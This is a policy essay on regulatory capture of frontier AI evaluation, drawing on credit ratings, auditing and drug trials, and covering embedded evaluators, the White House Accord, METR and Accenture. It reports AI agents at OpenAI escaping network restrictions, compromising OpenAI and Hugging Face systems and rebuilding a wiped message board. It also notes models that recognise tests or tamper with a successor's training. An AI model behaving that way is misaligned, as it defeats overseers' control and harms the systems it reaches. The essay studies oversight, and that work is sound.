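# Regulatory capture of AI evaluation and the case for separating oversight functions

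## What regulatory capture is and what oversight has to do

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own oversight away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Economists developed the idea by studying older regulated industries such as transport and utilities. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also hold most of the evidence about how dangerous those models are. Their overseers depend on them for access and technical explanations, and sometimes for money.

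An industry can influence oversight at three points. It can keep warning signs from reaching outsiders, soften the findings of whoever examines those signs, or dissuade the authorities from acting on harsh findings. A company that succeeds at one may not need the other two.

### Telling capture from ordinary failure

The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971, when he concluded that regulation is in general "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes this line as the seminal statement. Capture happens because the companies that gain from a rule have more reason to lobby than the public does. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households one dollar a year and brings five companies 20 million dollars each. Each company will hire a lobbyist, but no household will do so over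 a dollar. Mancur Olson had set out this logic of concentrated gains and diffuse costs in 1965. It explains why incumbents sometimes ask for strict regulation, because an established firm can afford a licensing regime that keeps newcomers out.

Later scholars widened the idea to include cases where an industry gets rules weakened or keeps them from being written. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study from RAND and Harvard, uses this wider sense, and most of the AI policy experts interviewed for it worried more about weak regulation than about excessive regulation. The term now covers opposite complaints. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company's advocacy of regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture. Opponents of self-regulation also accuse companies that want no binding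 rules of regulatory capture.

A word this elastic needs a test. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss pressed the point in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the volume they edited in 2014: a critic has to show capture and may not infer it from an outcome the critic dislikes. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the literature had already identified industry influence as the element that definitions share. Drawing on Carpenter and Dal Bó among others, Wei and colleagues set two conditions:

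1. A policy outcome runs against the public interest.
2. That outcome results from influence that the industry exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms.

Capture requires both conditions. A regulator who misreads ambiguous data makes an honest error, and an agency with too few engineers to read the data is incompetent. Neither is capture, though the public may suffer equally in each case. (If the industry lobbied to keep the agency's budget small, the second condition becomes relevant again.) It is also not capture when a company's engineers explain how their system works and the rule improves as a result. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially in a field as technical as AI. It is harder to decide whether it is capture when an engineer tells the regulator only true things but chooses which ones to share.

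Proving the first condition requires a standard, and people disagree about what it should be. The interviewees gave 14 distinct goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up nearly as often. Evaluation is easier to judge than policy as a whole because the question is narrower. It is whether an assessor with the same evidence and no stake in the answer would have reached the same finding. Researchers in finance and medicine can approach that question with data by comparing many findings with who paid for them and what happened afterwards.

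The second condition is even harder because most influence happens in private. Wei and colleagues therefore relied on interviews, held in January and February 2024, with people outside the companies that develop general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Most interviewees did not think US policy was captured at the time. Their answers are weak evidence about 2026, but their caution still applies. Wei and colleagues warn that an accusation of capture can be premature while the rules are under debate.

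Their framework also covers influence through intermediaries, including academics, the media and private regulators. An outside AI evaluator is one such intermediary. By their definition, a company that skews an evaluator's report has captured policy only if the report then skews a decision, so anyone studying the capture of evaluation has to trace each finding to the person who acts on it.

### Sensing, evaluation and response

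Oversight of a dangerous product has three functions. Sensing is collecting signs that something may be wrong, through incident reports, logs, complaints and monitoring. Evaluation is testing a system or examining evidence to judge how dangerous it is. Response is the binding action that follows a finding, such as a delay, a restriction, a recall, a penalty or a permission. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control over AI as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and stop or constrain the action while that can still change the outcome. Under this definition, warning, auditing and publishing do not amount to control.

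Rosenbacke and colleagues recount an incident at OpenAI that illustrates how the functions depend on each other. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Sensing had produced a signal that nobody evaluated correctly for about two months. OpenAI also rebuilt a service that the agents had been using and wiped the message board they had set up there. Within days of the evaluations restarting, the agents had built another board. A response changes the system under oversight, so sensing has to begin again afterwards, and the three functions form a loop.

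Other industries allocate these jobs in ways that took decades to settle. In simplified form, and for the United States:

| Function | Bank | Medicine | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The bank's risk staff and internal auditors; government examiners, some of them on site | The manufacturer, which must pass on reports of serious side effects; doctors and patients | Mostly the developer, through its logs, monitoring and staff |
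| Evaluation | Government examiners; private auditors and rating agencies | The manufacturer runs the trials; the regulator's scientists review the data | Mostly the developer; outside evaluators and government institutes to which it gives access |
| Response | Bank regulators, through orders, penalties and closure | The drug regulator, through refusal, changes to the label or withdrawal of approval | Mostly the developer's management |

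Banking and medicine both give the company a part in its own oversight. A drug maker, for example, runs the trials of its own drug. The sharpest contrast with AI is in the response to problems. A bank or a drug maker faces a public body that has legal power to act and that the company's management cannot overrule. In AI, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the companies build and decide, independent evaluators can look and warn but not stop, and governments can regulate only within their borders. The evaluators lack stop authority, which is the power to halt a defined action, such as a training run or a release, held by someone the company cannot dismiss.

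Dickinson takes Stigler's thesis as a reason to write less AI-specific law, rather than give that power to a specialised regulator. Dickinson argues that legislatures and agencies are slow and prone to capture by their best-organised constituents, so the largest technology companies will shape the rules meant for them. General law on injury, contract and crime already applies to AI, and courts can extend it case by case. This argument is persuasive where a court can remedy the harm, as when a chatbot defames someone. It is weaker where the harm is irreversible, because a court generally waits for an injured party, and a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, cannot recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that control over such decisions exists only if someone can intervene beforehand.

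### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers who check safety-critical software divide an evaluator's independence into three properties, set out in the standard IEEE 1012, though people often speak of it as one. The same division works well for AI.

Technical independence means that the assessors did not build the system and that they form their own view of what could go wrong, using their own methods where possible. Managerial independence means that the assessors decide what to examine, when and how, and can report a finding without needing approval from the people they are assessing. Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the budget, so the developer cannot stop an awkward inquiry by cutting its funds.

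An evaluator can have one of these and lack the others. A publicly funded university laboratory may be financially independent of the developer but run only tests that the developer wrote. An assessor with excellent methods and charity funding may still need the developer's permission to open each log file. Physical distance is also a poor guide to independence. Rosenbacke and colleagues count an outside checker as independent if the checker neither takes the organisation's money nor answers to it, even when the checker works inside its building.

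Structural separation goes further by placing oversight functions in bodies that do not share management, budget or power of dismissal with each other or with the regulated company. A board committee does not qualify, nor does an auditor the company can replace.

### The voluntary commitments of autumn 2026

The OpenAI incident prompted a series of promises. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the first on 12 September, Amodei's commitment that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models, meaning how far the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. Their role would cover training as well as the finished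 model. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff, and called on governments to require it of other developers. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. In the terms used here, the pledge gives outsiders a share in sensing and evaluation. However, the role as Amodei outlines it includes no power to halt anything, whereas a bank supervisor has the backing of an enforcement agency.

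On 29 September President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to establish:

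1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls operate as intended and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
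4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Sensing happens in the first layer and response in the fourth, both inside the company. An outsider is involved only in the third, to judge the company's controls, a narrower job than judging how dangerous the model is. The board committee may be independent of management, but its members still owe their duties to the company.

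The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its text leaves room for later laws. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, observed that the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of the measures. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed a path towards self-regulation but listed open questions. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Amodei, who had just signed the Accord, told reporters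 it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Trump announced a task force in early October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), and it had adopted its charter by the middle of the month (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). In November Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed legislation that would include them. The task force met the six companies on 3 December. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire its own external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same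 date each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The agreement resembles an outcome of capture that one of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had named, in which regulation is confined to industry self-regulation. Company representatives sat at the table on the day of signing, and Trump said that he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement. The companies therefore had an opportunity to influence the agreement, but this does not establish that their influence produced the outcome, as the second condition for capture requires. Trump had promised that same day never to stifle the technology, so a voluntary deal might have emerged without any lobbying, and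 Amodei has publicly asked for binding law.

The arrangement can still leave oversight easy to capture, and the proposed remedy is structural separation. The strong claim is that sensing, evaluation and response each need a separate body, independent of the company and of one another, because control of one function can disable the rest. An evaluator who never receives the warning signs has nothing to examine, and a regulator who receives a softened finding has no grounds to act. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are already held by different parties, with no structure connecting them. Each additional boundary is another place where a warning can stall, and OpenAI's engineers needed about two months to understand traffic on their own network. The case for separation therefore holds only if the reduction in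 bias outweighs the added delay.

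## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Economists have measured how payment biases judgment, most thoroughly in credit ratings. Since the 1970s, the companies and banks that issue bonds have chosen and paid the agencies that rate those bonds, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Much of AI evaluation now works the same way, and the signatories of the White House Accord will also hire their own auditors.

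### How banks bought ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, expressed as a letter grade with AAA at the top. Before 2008, the most lucrative ratings were for structured debt, which banks created by pooling thousands of mortgages or other loans and selling claims on the pool in slices. The slice with the first right to repayment could get an AAA grade even if many of the loans were risky. Some institutions could buy only highly rated debt, so the grade determined how much the bank could sell.

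A typical deal had four steps:

1. The bank showed the planned security to more than one agency, and each agency told the bank privately what grade to expect.
2. The bank compared the answers. It could alter the security to reach the grade it wanted, or approach another agency.
3. The bank paid the agency whose grade it preferred, and only that grade became public.
4. The bank took its next deal to an agency that had been accommodating.

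This practice is called ratings shopping. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive: "The banks pay only if [the ratings agency] delivers the desired rating."

The fourth step mattered because the agencies had few customers. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites an inquiry by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the sampled deals built on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). An agency that disappointed one arranger risked losing a long series of fees.

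### Honest raters can still produce inflated ratings

Published grades would have been too high even if every agency had been honest. Suppose three agencies grade the same bond and the bank publishes only the highest grade. Each grade equals the bond's true quality plus an independent random error drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so no agency favours the bank.

That grade falls below the truth only when all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. The average overstatement is the expected value of the largest of three draws from a standard bell curve, 3/(2√π), or about 0.85 standard deviations. If the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale, a bond that deserves 70 will appear on average at about 74. Each extra opinion makes the problem worse:

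| Opinions the issuer collects | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | Chance that the published grade is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 97% |

The same three opinions would help readers if the issuer had to publish them all. Their average has no bias, and its typical error is 0.58 standard deviations, smaller than that of any single agency. The damage comes from letting the issuer choose which opinions appear. Shopping helps the issuer less when the agencies tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement drops from 0.85 to 0.60 standard deviations, but the shared mistakes then affect every grade.

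Skreta and Veldkamp used this mechanism to explain why an upward bias in ratings became apparent only in the 2000s, although issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s. They attribute this to the growing complexity of the assets. Agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so the issuer gains little from a second opinion. But they disagree widely about a complicated security, so the most favorable of several opinions can be far from the truth. In the model, more competition between agencies makes the bias worse because the issuer has more opinions to choose from. Having investors pay would reduce the bias, but could also destroy the market for ratings, since each investor would prefer to let somebody else pay.

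Frontier AI models are more like complicated securities than simple bonds. Evaluators have no long record of failures to calibrate their methods against, and competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model.

### When reputation restrains a rater

Rating agencies have long replied that misleading investors would be against their own interests, because a rating nobody trusts is worthless. Bolton and colleagues worked out when this holds. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one sometimes does. The agency sets a fee, receives an imperfect private signal of quality and offers the issuer a report. The issuer buys only favourable reports, so the agency earns nothing by reporting bad news. If the investment later defaults, investors discover whether the agency lied and, if it did, ignore its reports from then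 on.

An agency that has seen a bad signal therefore compares its fee with an expected cost:

probability that the signal is right × probability that a bad investment defaults × value of the agency's future business

Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time, and the future business is worth $50 million. The expected cost of lying is $8 million, so lying for a $5 million fee is unprofitable. In a boom, bad investments might default only 5% of the time. The expected cost then drops to $2 million, and the same fee makes lying profitable.

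In the model, some investors understand the conflict of interest and discount the agency's ratings, while others take them at face value. The more trusting investors there are, the more an inflated rating is worth to the issuer and the higher the fee the agency can charge. Bolton and colleagues also predict more inflation for issuers that bring repeat business or large deals. For a broad range of cases, they find that two competing agencies serve the market less well than a monopoly, because the issuer can choose to buy only the more favorable rating.

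The model probably exaggerates the power of reputation. It assumes that investors can always distinguish a lie from an honest mistake after a default, an assumption that Bolton and colleagues call "somewhat extreme". Reputation does seem to keep rating agencies honest about ordinary corporate bonds, where defaults are well documented. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, economists at the US Federal Reserve, concluded in 2003 that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest in the agencies' changes to corporate ratings.

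Concern for its reputation does less to keep an AI evaluator accurate about rare disasters than about things users can soon check, such as how often a model gives wrong answers or how easily it can be tricked into ignoring its safeguards. If an evaluator understates the risk of a disaster that has a one in a hundred chance of happening, then 99 times out of 100 the disaster doesn't happen and the evaluator appears to have been right.

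### Evidence from ratings data

The closest thing to an experiment on the effect of who pays came in the 1970s, when Moody's began charging issuers several years before Standard & Poor's (S&P) did. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While investors still paid S&P, its grades were lower than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers in 1974, its grades rose and the gap disappeared. Higher grades are not necessarily less accurate, and S&P might have changed its methods for other reasons. However, its grades rose only for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit quality, where it had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, and an unrelated change of methods would not obviously produce that pattern.

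The evidence on competition is more disputed. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). Fitch's market share grew at different rates in different industries, so they could compare Moody's and S&P's ratings where Fitch's share was large with those where it was small. As Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less accurately. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined the relationship in 2015 and attributed the higher ratings to differences between industries rather than to competition. Competition may therefore do less harm than Becker and Milbourn's results suggest, but neither study gives reason to expect it to remove the bias.

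In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities built from pools of other debts. They compared the share of each CDO that a leading agency rated AAA with the share that the agency's own model would have rated AAA. The agency often rated a larger share AAA than its model implied. The increases were largest for CDOs where the model implied the smallest AAA share, and those with the largest increases later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA, a lower grade.

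These adjustments show that shopping among honest raters cannot be the whole explanation. A 2013 follow-up study by Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Tang tested this. If the agencies had been honest and the banks had merely selected the best grades, slices graded AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than slices graded AAA by only one of them. The slices with two AAA grades defaulted more often. The agencies were also more likely to adjust a grade upwards when the competitor's assumptions were more lenient, because they wanted to keep the business.

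Both mechanisms matter for AI because they need different remedies. Publishing every evaluator's findings would prevent shopping, but it would not help if all the evaluators had softened their findings to win the next contract.

### Auditors who also sell advice

A client can pay an evaluator for other services as well as for the evaluation. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from Enron's audit in 2000 and about $27 million from other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed in late 2001 after its accounts proved misleading. Andersen's fear for its reputation had not prevented the failure, and by the time the firm lost its clients and stopped auditing public companies in 2002, investors had already lost their money.

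Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars auditors from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping and financial system design, to companies they audit. It also has a committee of independent directors, rather than management, hire the auditor, though the audited company still pays. Research from the same period on auditors' consulting fees gave mixed results. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson linked the fees to signs of manipulated earnings, while Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that the fees did not make auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. Congress therefore acted on a plausible conflict of interest before researchers agreed on how much harm it did.

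### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic announced the best-known paid evaluation arrangement in frontier AI on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will lead the work. Its staff will assess the alignment of Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and red-team them, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation.

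Anthropic will fund the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic also acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

Accenture's commercial interest in Anthropic's success goes far beyond the evaluation work. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's family of models, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which the announcement called the tool's largest deployment ever, according to TechInformed. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation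 Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025).

Accenture is so large that losing the contract would barely affect it. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, the payments would average less than 0.3% of that revenue. The stronger incentive comes from Accenture's business of installing Claude for other companies, because a finding that Claude is unsafe could reduce demand for that service. Accenture also has reasons to be accurate. Its clients would blame it if a model it had recommended caused serious harm, and its partnership with OpenAI gives it an alternative to Anthropic. But that partnership also gives Accenture a stake in the whole industry's reputation, so it is not a neutral judge of Anthropic's rivals either.

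Financial auditors face stricter rules. The SEC generally does not treat an auditor as independent if it has a direct business relationship with the company it audits, other than providing professional services or buying from the company as an ordinary consumer. Accenture's use of Claude Code might qualify as an ordinary purchase, but the joint business group probably would not.

Evaluators proposed a similar rule for AI on the day of the Accenture announcement. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Under its conditions, embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. They should also be confident of keeping their funding after an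 unflattering report. The Accenture arrangement appears to fail the condition on other business.

Four weeks later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly meet this test of independence because of its size. The forum's condition is stricter because it covers any significant business, whether or not the evaluator could survive without it. Evidence from credit ratings favours the stricter condition. Moody's and S&P could each have survived the loss of any one bond issuer, yet S&P's grades rose most where the expected fees were largest.

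### Evaluators who take no fee

Some evaluators avoid the problem of fees by not charging developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has relied on donations instead, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit focused on biological risks, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

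A nonprofit that takes no fee still depends on the developer for access to its models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a newsletter article by SE Gyges, argues that it is not, partly because METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. The point about dependence is sound, and it may apply more strongly to METR than to Accenture. A consultancy that loses one developer's business has thousands of other clients. A nonprofit that examines frontier models has only a handful of developers to study, and if several withdrew access, its donors would have little reason to keep funding it. However, METR does not sell Anthropic's products, so a harsh finding costs it no revenue.

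Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers control the terms of an evaluation whether they pay for it or merely allow it. Payment can create a conflict of interest, while unpaid evaluators lack a dependable incentive and may still face limits on what they can report. All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluators would gain from the mandatory funding they recommend, but their account of the problem does not depend on that recommendation.

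### The case against developers hiring their referees

Legislators have begun to give an official role to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems against set criteria. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to have a licensed IVO assess them every six months. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 creating a pilot programme with up to five IVOs.

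AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* supports outside verification but objects to this design because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. IVOs that compete for customers have an incentive to be easier to satisfy than their rivals. The essay instead proposes mandatory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments.

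The history of credit ratings gives reason to doubt one possible defence of licensing, that the government would exclude incompetent or corrupt IVOs. The SEC created an official category of recognised rating agencies in 1975, and mergers later reduced the original seven members to three. Recognition kept newcomers out, but issuers could still choose among the recognised agencies. Recognition also increased demand for high grades, because regulators and investors wrote the recognised ratings into their rules. Connecticut's programme could have a similar effect. Certification would help companies defend themselves in court, so they would want it even if it revealed little about a system's safety.

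Developers have a legitimate interest in who examines them. They may know better than an official which teams have the technical skill to test a new model and can keep sensitive information secure. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let a developer object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but not pick the replacement. A company can also pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Since 1992, for example, drug makers have paid fees that help fund reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration, but they cannot take an application to a more lenient reviewer. A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat supports going further and taking both the choice and the payment of auditors away from the audited firm.

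### Whether anyone else could pay

The developers' best defence is that models are improving now, while pooled funds do not yet exist and governments do not pay for embedded evaluation on this scale. While Anthropic waited for a better system, outsiders would see less of its training and internal decisions. An evaluator with a conflict of interest who can see these may discover more than an impartial one who can test only the finished product.

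Whether an imperfect evaluation is better than none depends on how people use it. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, an agency that inflates its ratings leaves the market worse off than no agency would, because trusting investors buy more than they would have without a rating. An evaluator's report could do similar harm if companies or officials treated it as a certificate of safety and relaxed their own checks. The harm is smaller when the report contains evidence that other experts can examine, so METR's commitment to publish is more valuable than an assurance without evidence from any evaluator.

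Even if a developer is the only available funder, it need not keep control over the money it provides. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta funded its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content on its platforms. Meta placed an initial $130 million in an irrevocable trust to cover six years, and the trust, rather than Meta, holds the board members' contracts. Meta cannot take this money back if it dislikes a decision, but it still decides whether to add more, so the board's independence is weakest when the trust runs low.

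A developer could get some of the benefits of a trust while still paying evaluators itself. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies under which issuers would pay them in advance, whatever grade they gave. Bolton and colleagues find that, in their model, this removes the agency's incentive to inflate a rating but does not stop the issuer from shopping for a better one. Preventing that also requires issuers to disclose every rating they request. Advance payment gives the agency less reason to invest in accurate work, because it has already collected its fee, so somebody has to inspect its methods. The equivalent for AI would be for developers to pay evaluators in advance, publicly list every evaluator they engage and publish each one's findings. Even then, an evaluator who hoped for another contract would have a reason to be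 lenient.

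## Who controls access, time and publication

An honest evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still give the public a false picture. The developer decides which version of a model the evaluator sees, for how long and with which internal records, and often has a say in what the evaluator may publish. Medical researchers have measured the effects control over publication can have, because medical regulators keep their own copy of the evidence.

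### Antidepressant trials that disappeared

A drug maker seeking approval in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit all the results, but it doesn't have to publish them in the medical journals where doctors read about the drug. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues compared the FDA's records with the published articles. They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, noted how the FDA had judged each trial and searched for the matching journal article.

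| FDA's judgment | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the result as positive anyway | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%, while the FDA had counted 38 in 74, or 51%. Articles presented 11 disappointing trials as successes, which did not require inventing data. The methods in those articles appeared to differ from the ones the companies had registered with the FDA in advance.

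Turner and colleagues calculated that the drugs beat a placebo by an average of 0.41 standard deviations in the articles, but by 0.31 in the FDA's data. All 12 drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's data, but a doctor relying on the articles to weigh a modest benefit against side effects was using a figure about a third too high. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld results or journals had rejected them.

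*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a broader review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the Cochrane network of medical reviewers, found a similar pattern. It pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often and drew favourable conclusions 34% more often. Companies may simply test more promising products. However, the usual checks of a study's quality did not explain the gap, and sponsored studies did better on one of them, whether patients were kept from knowing which treatment they were getting. The bias may come from choices about what to compare and what to publish, so a careful reader of a single report can miss it.

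The problem has shrunk but not disappeared. When Turner and others repeated the analysis in 2022 for four newer antidepressants, they found articles that accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, compared with 3 of 36 in the earlier study. Between the two studies, Congress had required companies to register most trials publicly and post the results, though journals had also tightened their own rules.

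### What silence tells a reader

The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations. Suppose five evaluators test one model. Each gives a safe model a good report 90% of the time and a dangerous model a good report 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. A reader who starts with even odds sees two good reports and nothing else. Each report multiplies the odds of safety by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the reader puts the odds at about 20 to 1 that the model is safe.

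Then the reader learns that the developer blocked three bad reports. Each blocked report multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth. The odds are now about 25 to 1 that the model is dangerous, even though both published reports were honest.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed when a seller gains nothing by withholding evidence. If buyers know that the seller has evidence and could disclose it, they assume the worst when the seller doesn't, so sellers disclose everything except the worst evidence. This reasoning fails if buyers don't know the evidence exists, or if the seller has a legitimate reason to withhold it. AI developers often have such a reason, and readers can't tell a report withheld to protect a trade secret from one withheld because it was damning. An evaluator's right to announce that something is missing is therefore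 valuable.

### Which version of the model, and for how many days

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that the developer was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late:

- A misaligned model can do damage inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor.
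- Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see by questioning the model.
- Models can recognise that they are in a test, and may behave differently when they do.

OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face during internal training and evaluations, which supports the first two points. Apollo Research encountered the third problem in a 2025 study with OpenAI, where results were harder to interpret because models increasingly recognised the test environments. Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, had an interest in the argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator. OpenAI made it one seven weeks later. Apollo wants training-run assessments to become standard practice instead, with outsiders examining intermediate checkpoints, training data, reward signals and the developer's response to warning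 signs.

Testers also need time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had allowed six months of testing before it launched GPT-4, but had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test newer models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. After a short test, testers tend to report that they "found no evidence" of a danger, which may be true but which a hurried reader takes as reassurance.

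### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR's position at Anthropic improved during 2026, but the review it published in October was agreed before the new arrangements. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed those terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

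An unused veto can still affect a report, because a writer who knows about it may soften a sentence in advance. METR's record gives some reason to think its staff resist this. In May, METR (2026) published its opinion that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. It published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see what it had thought before Anthropic's planned corrections.

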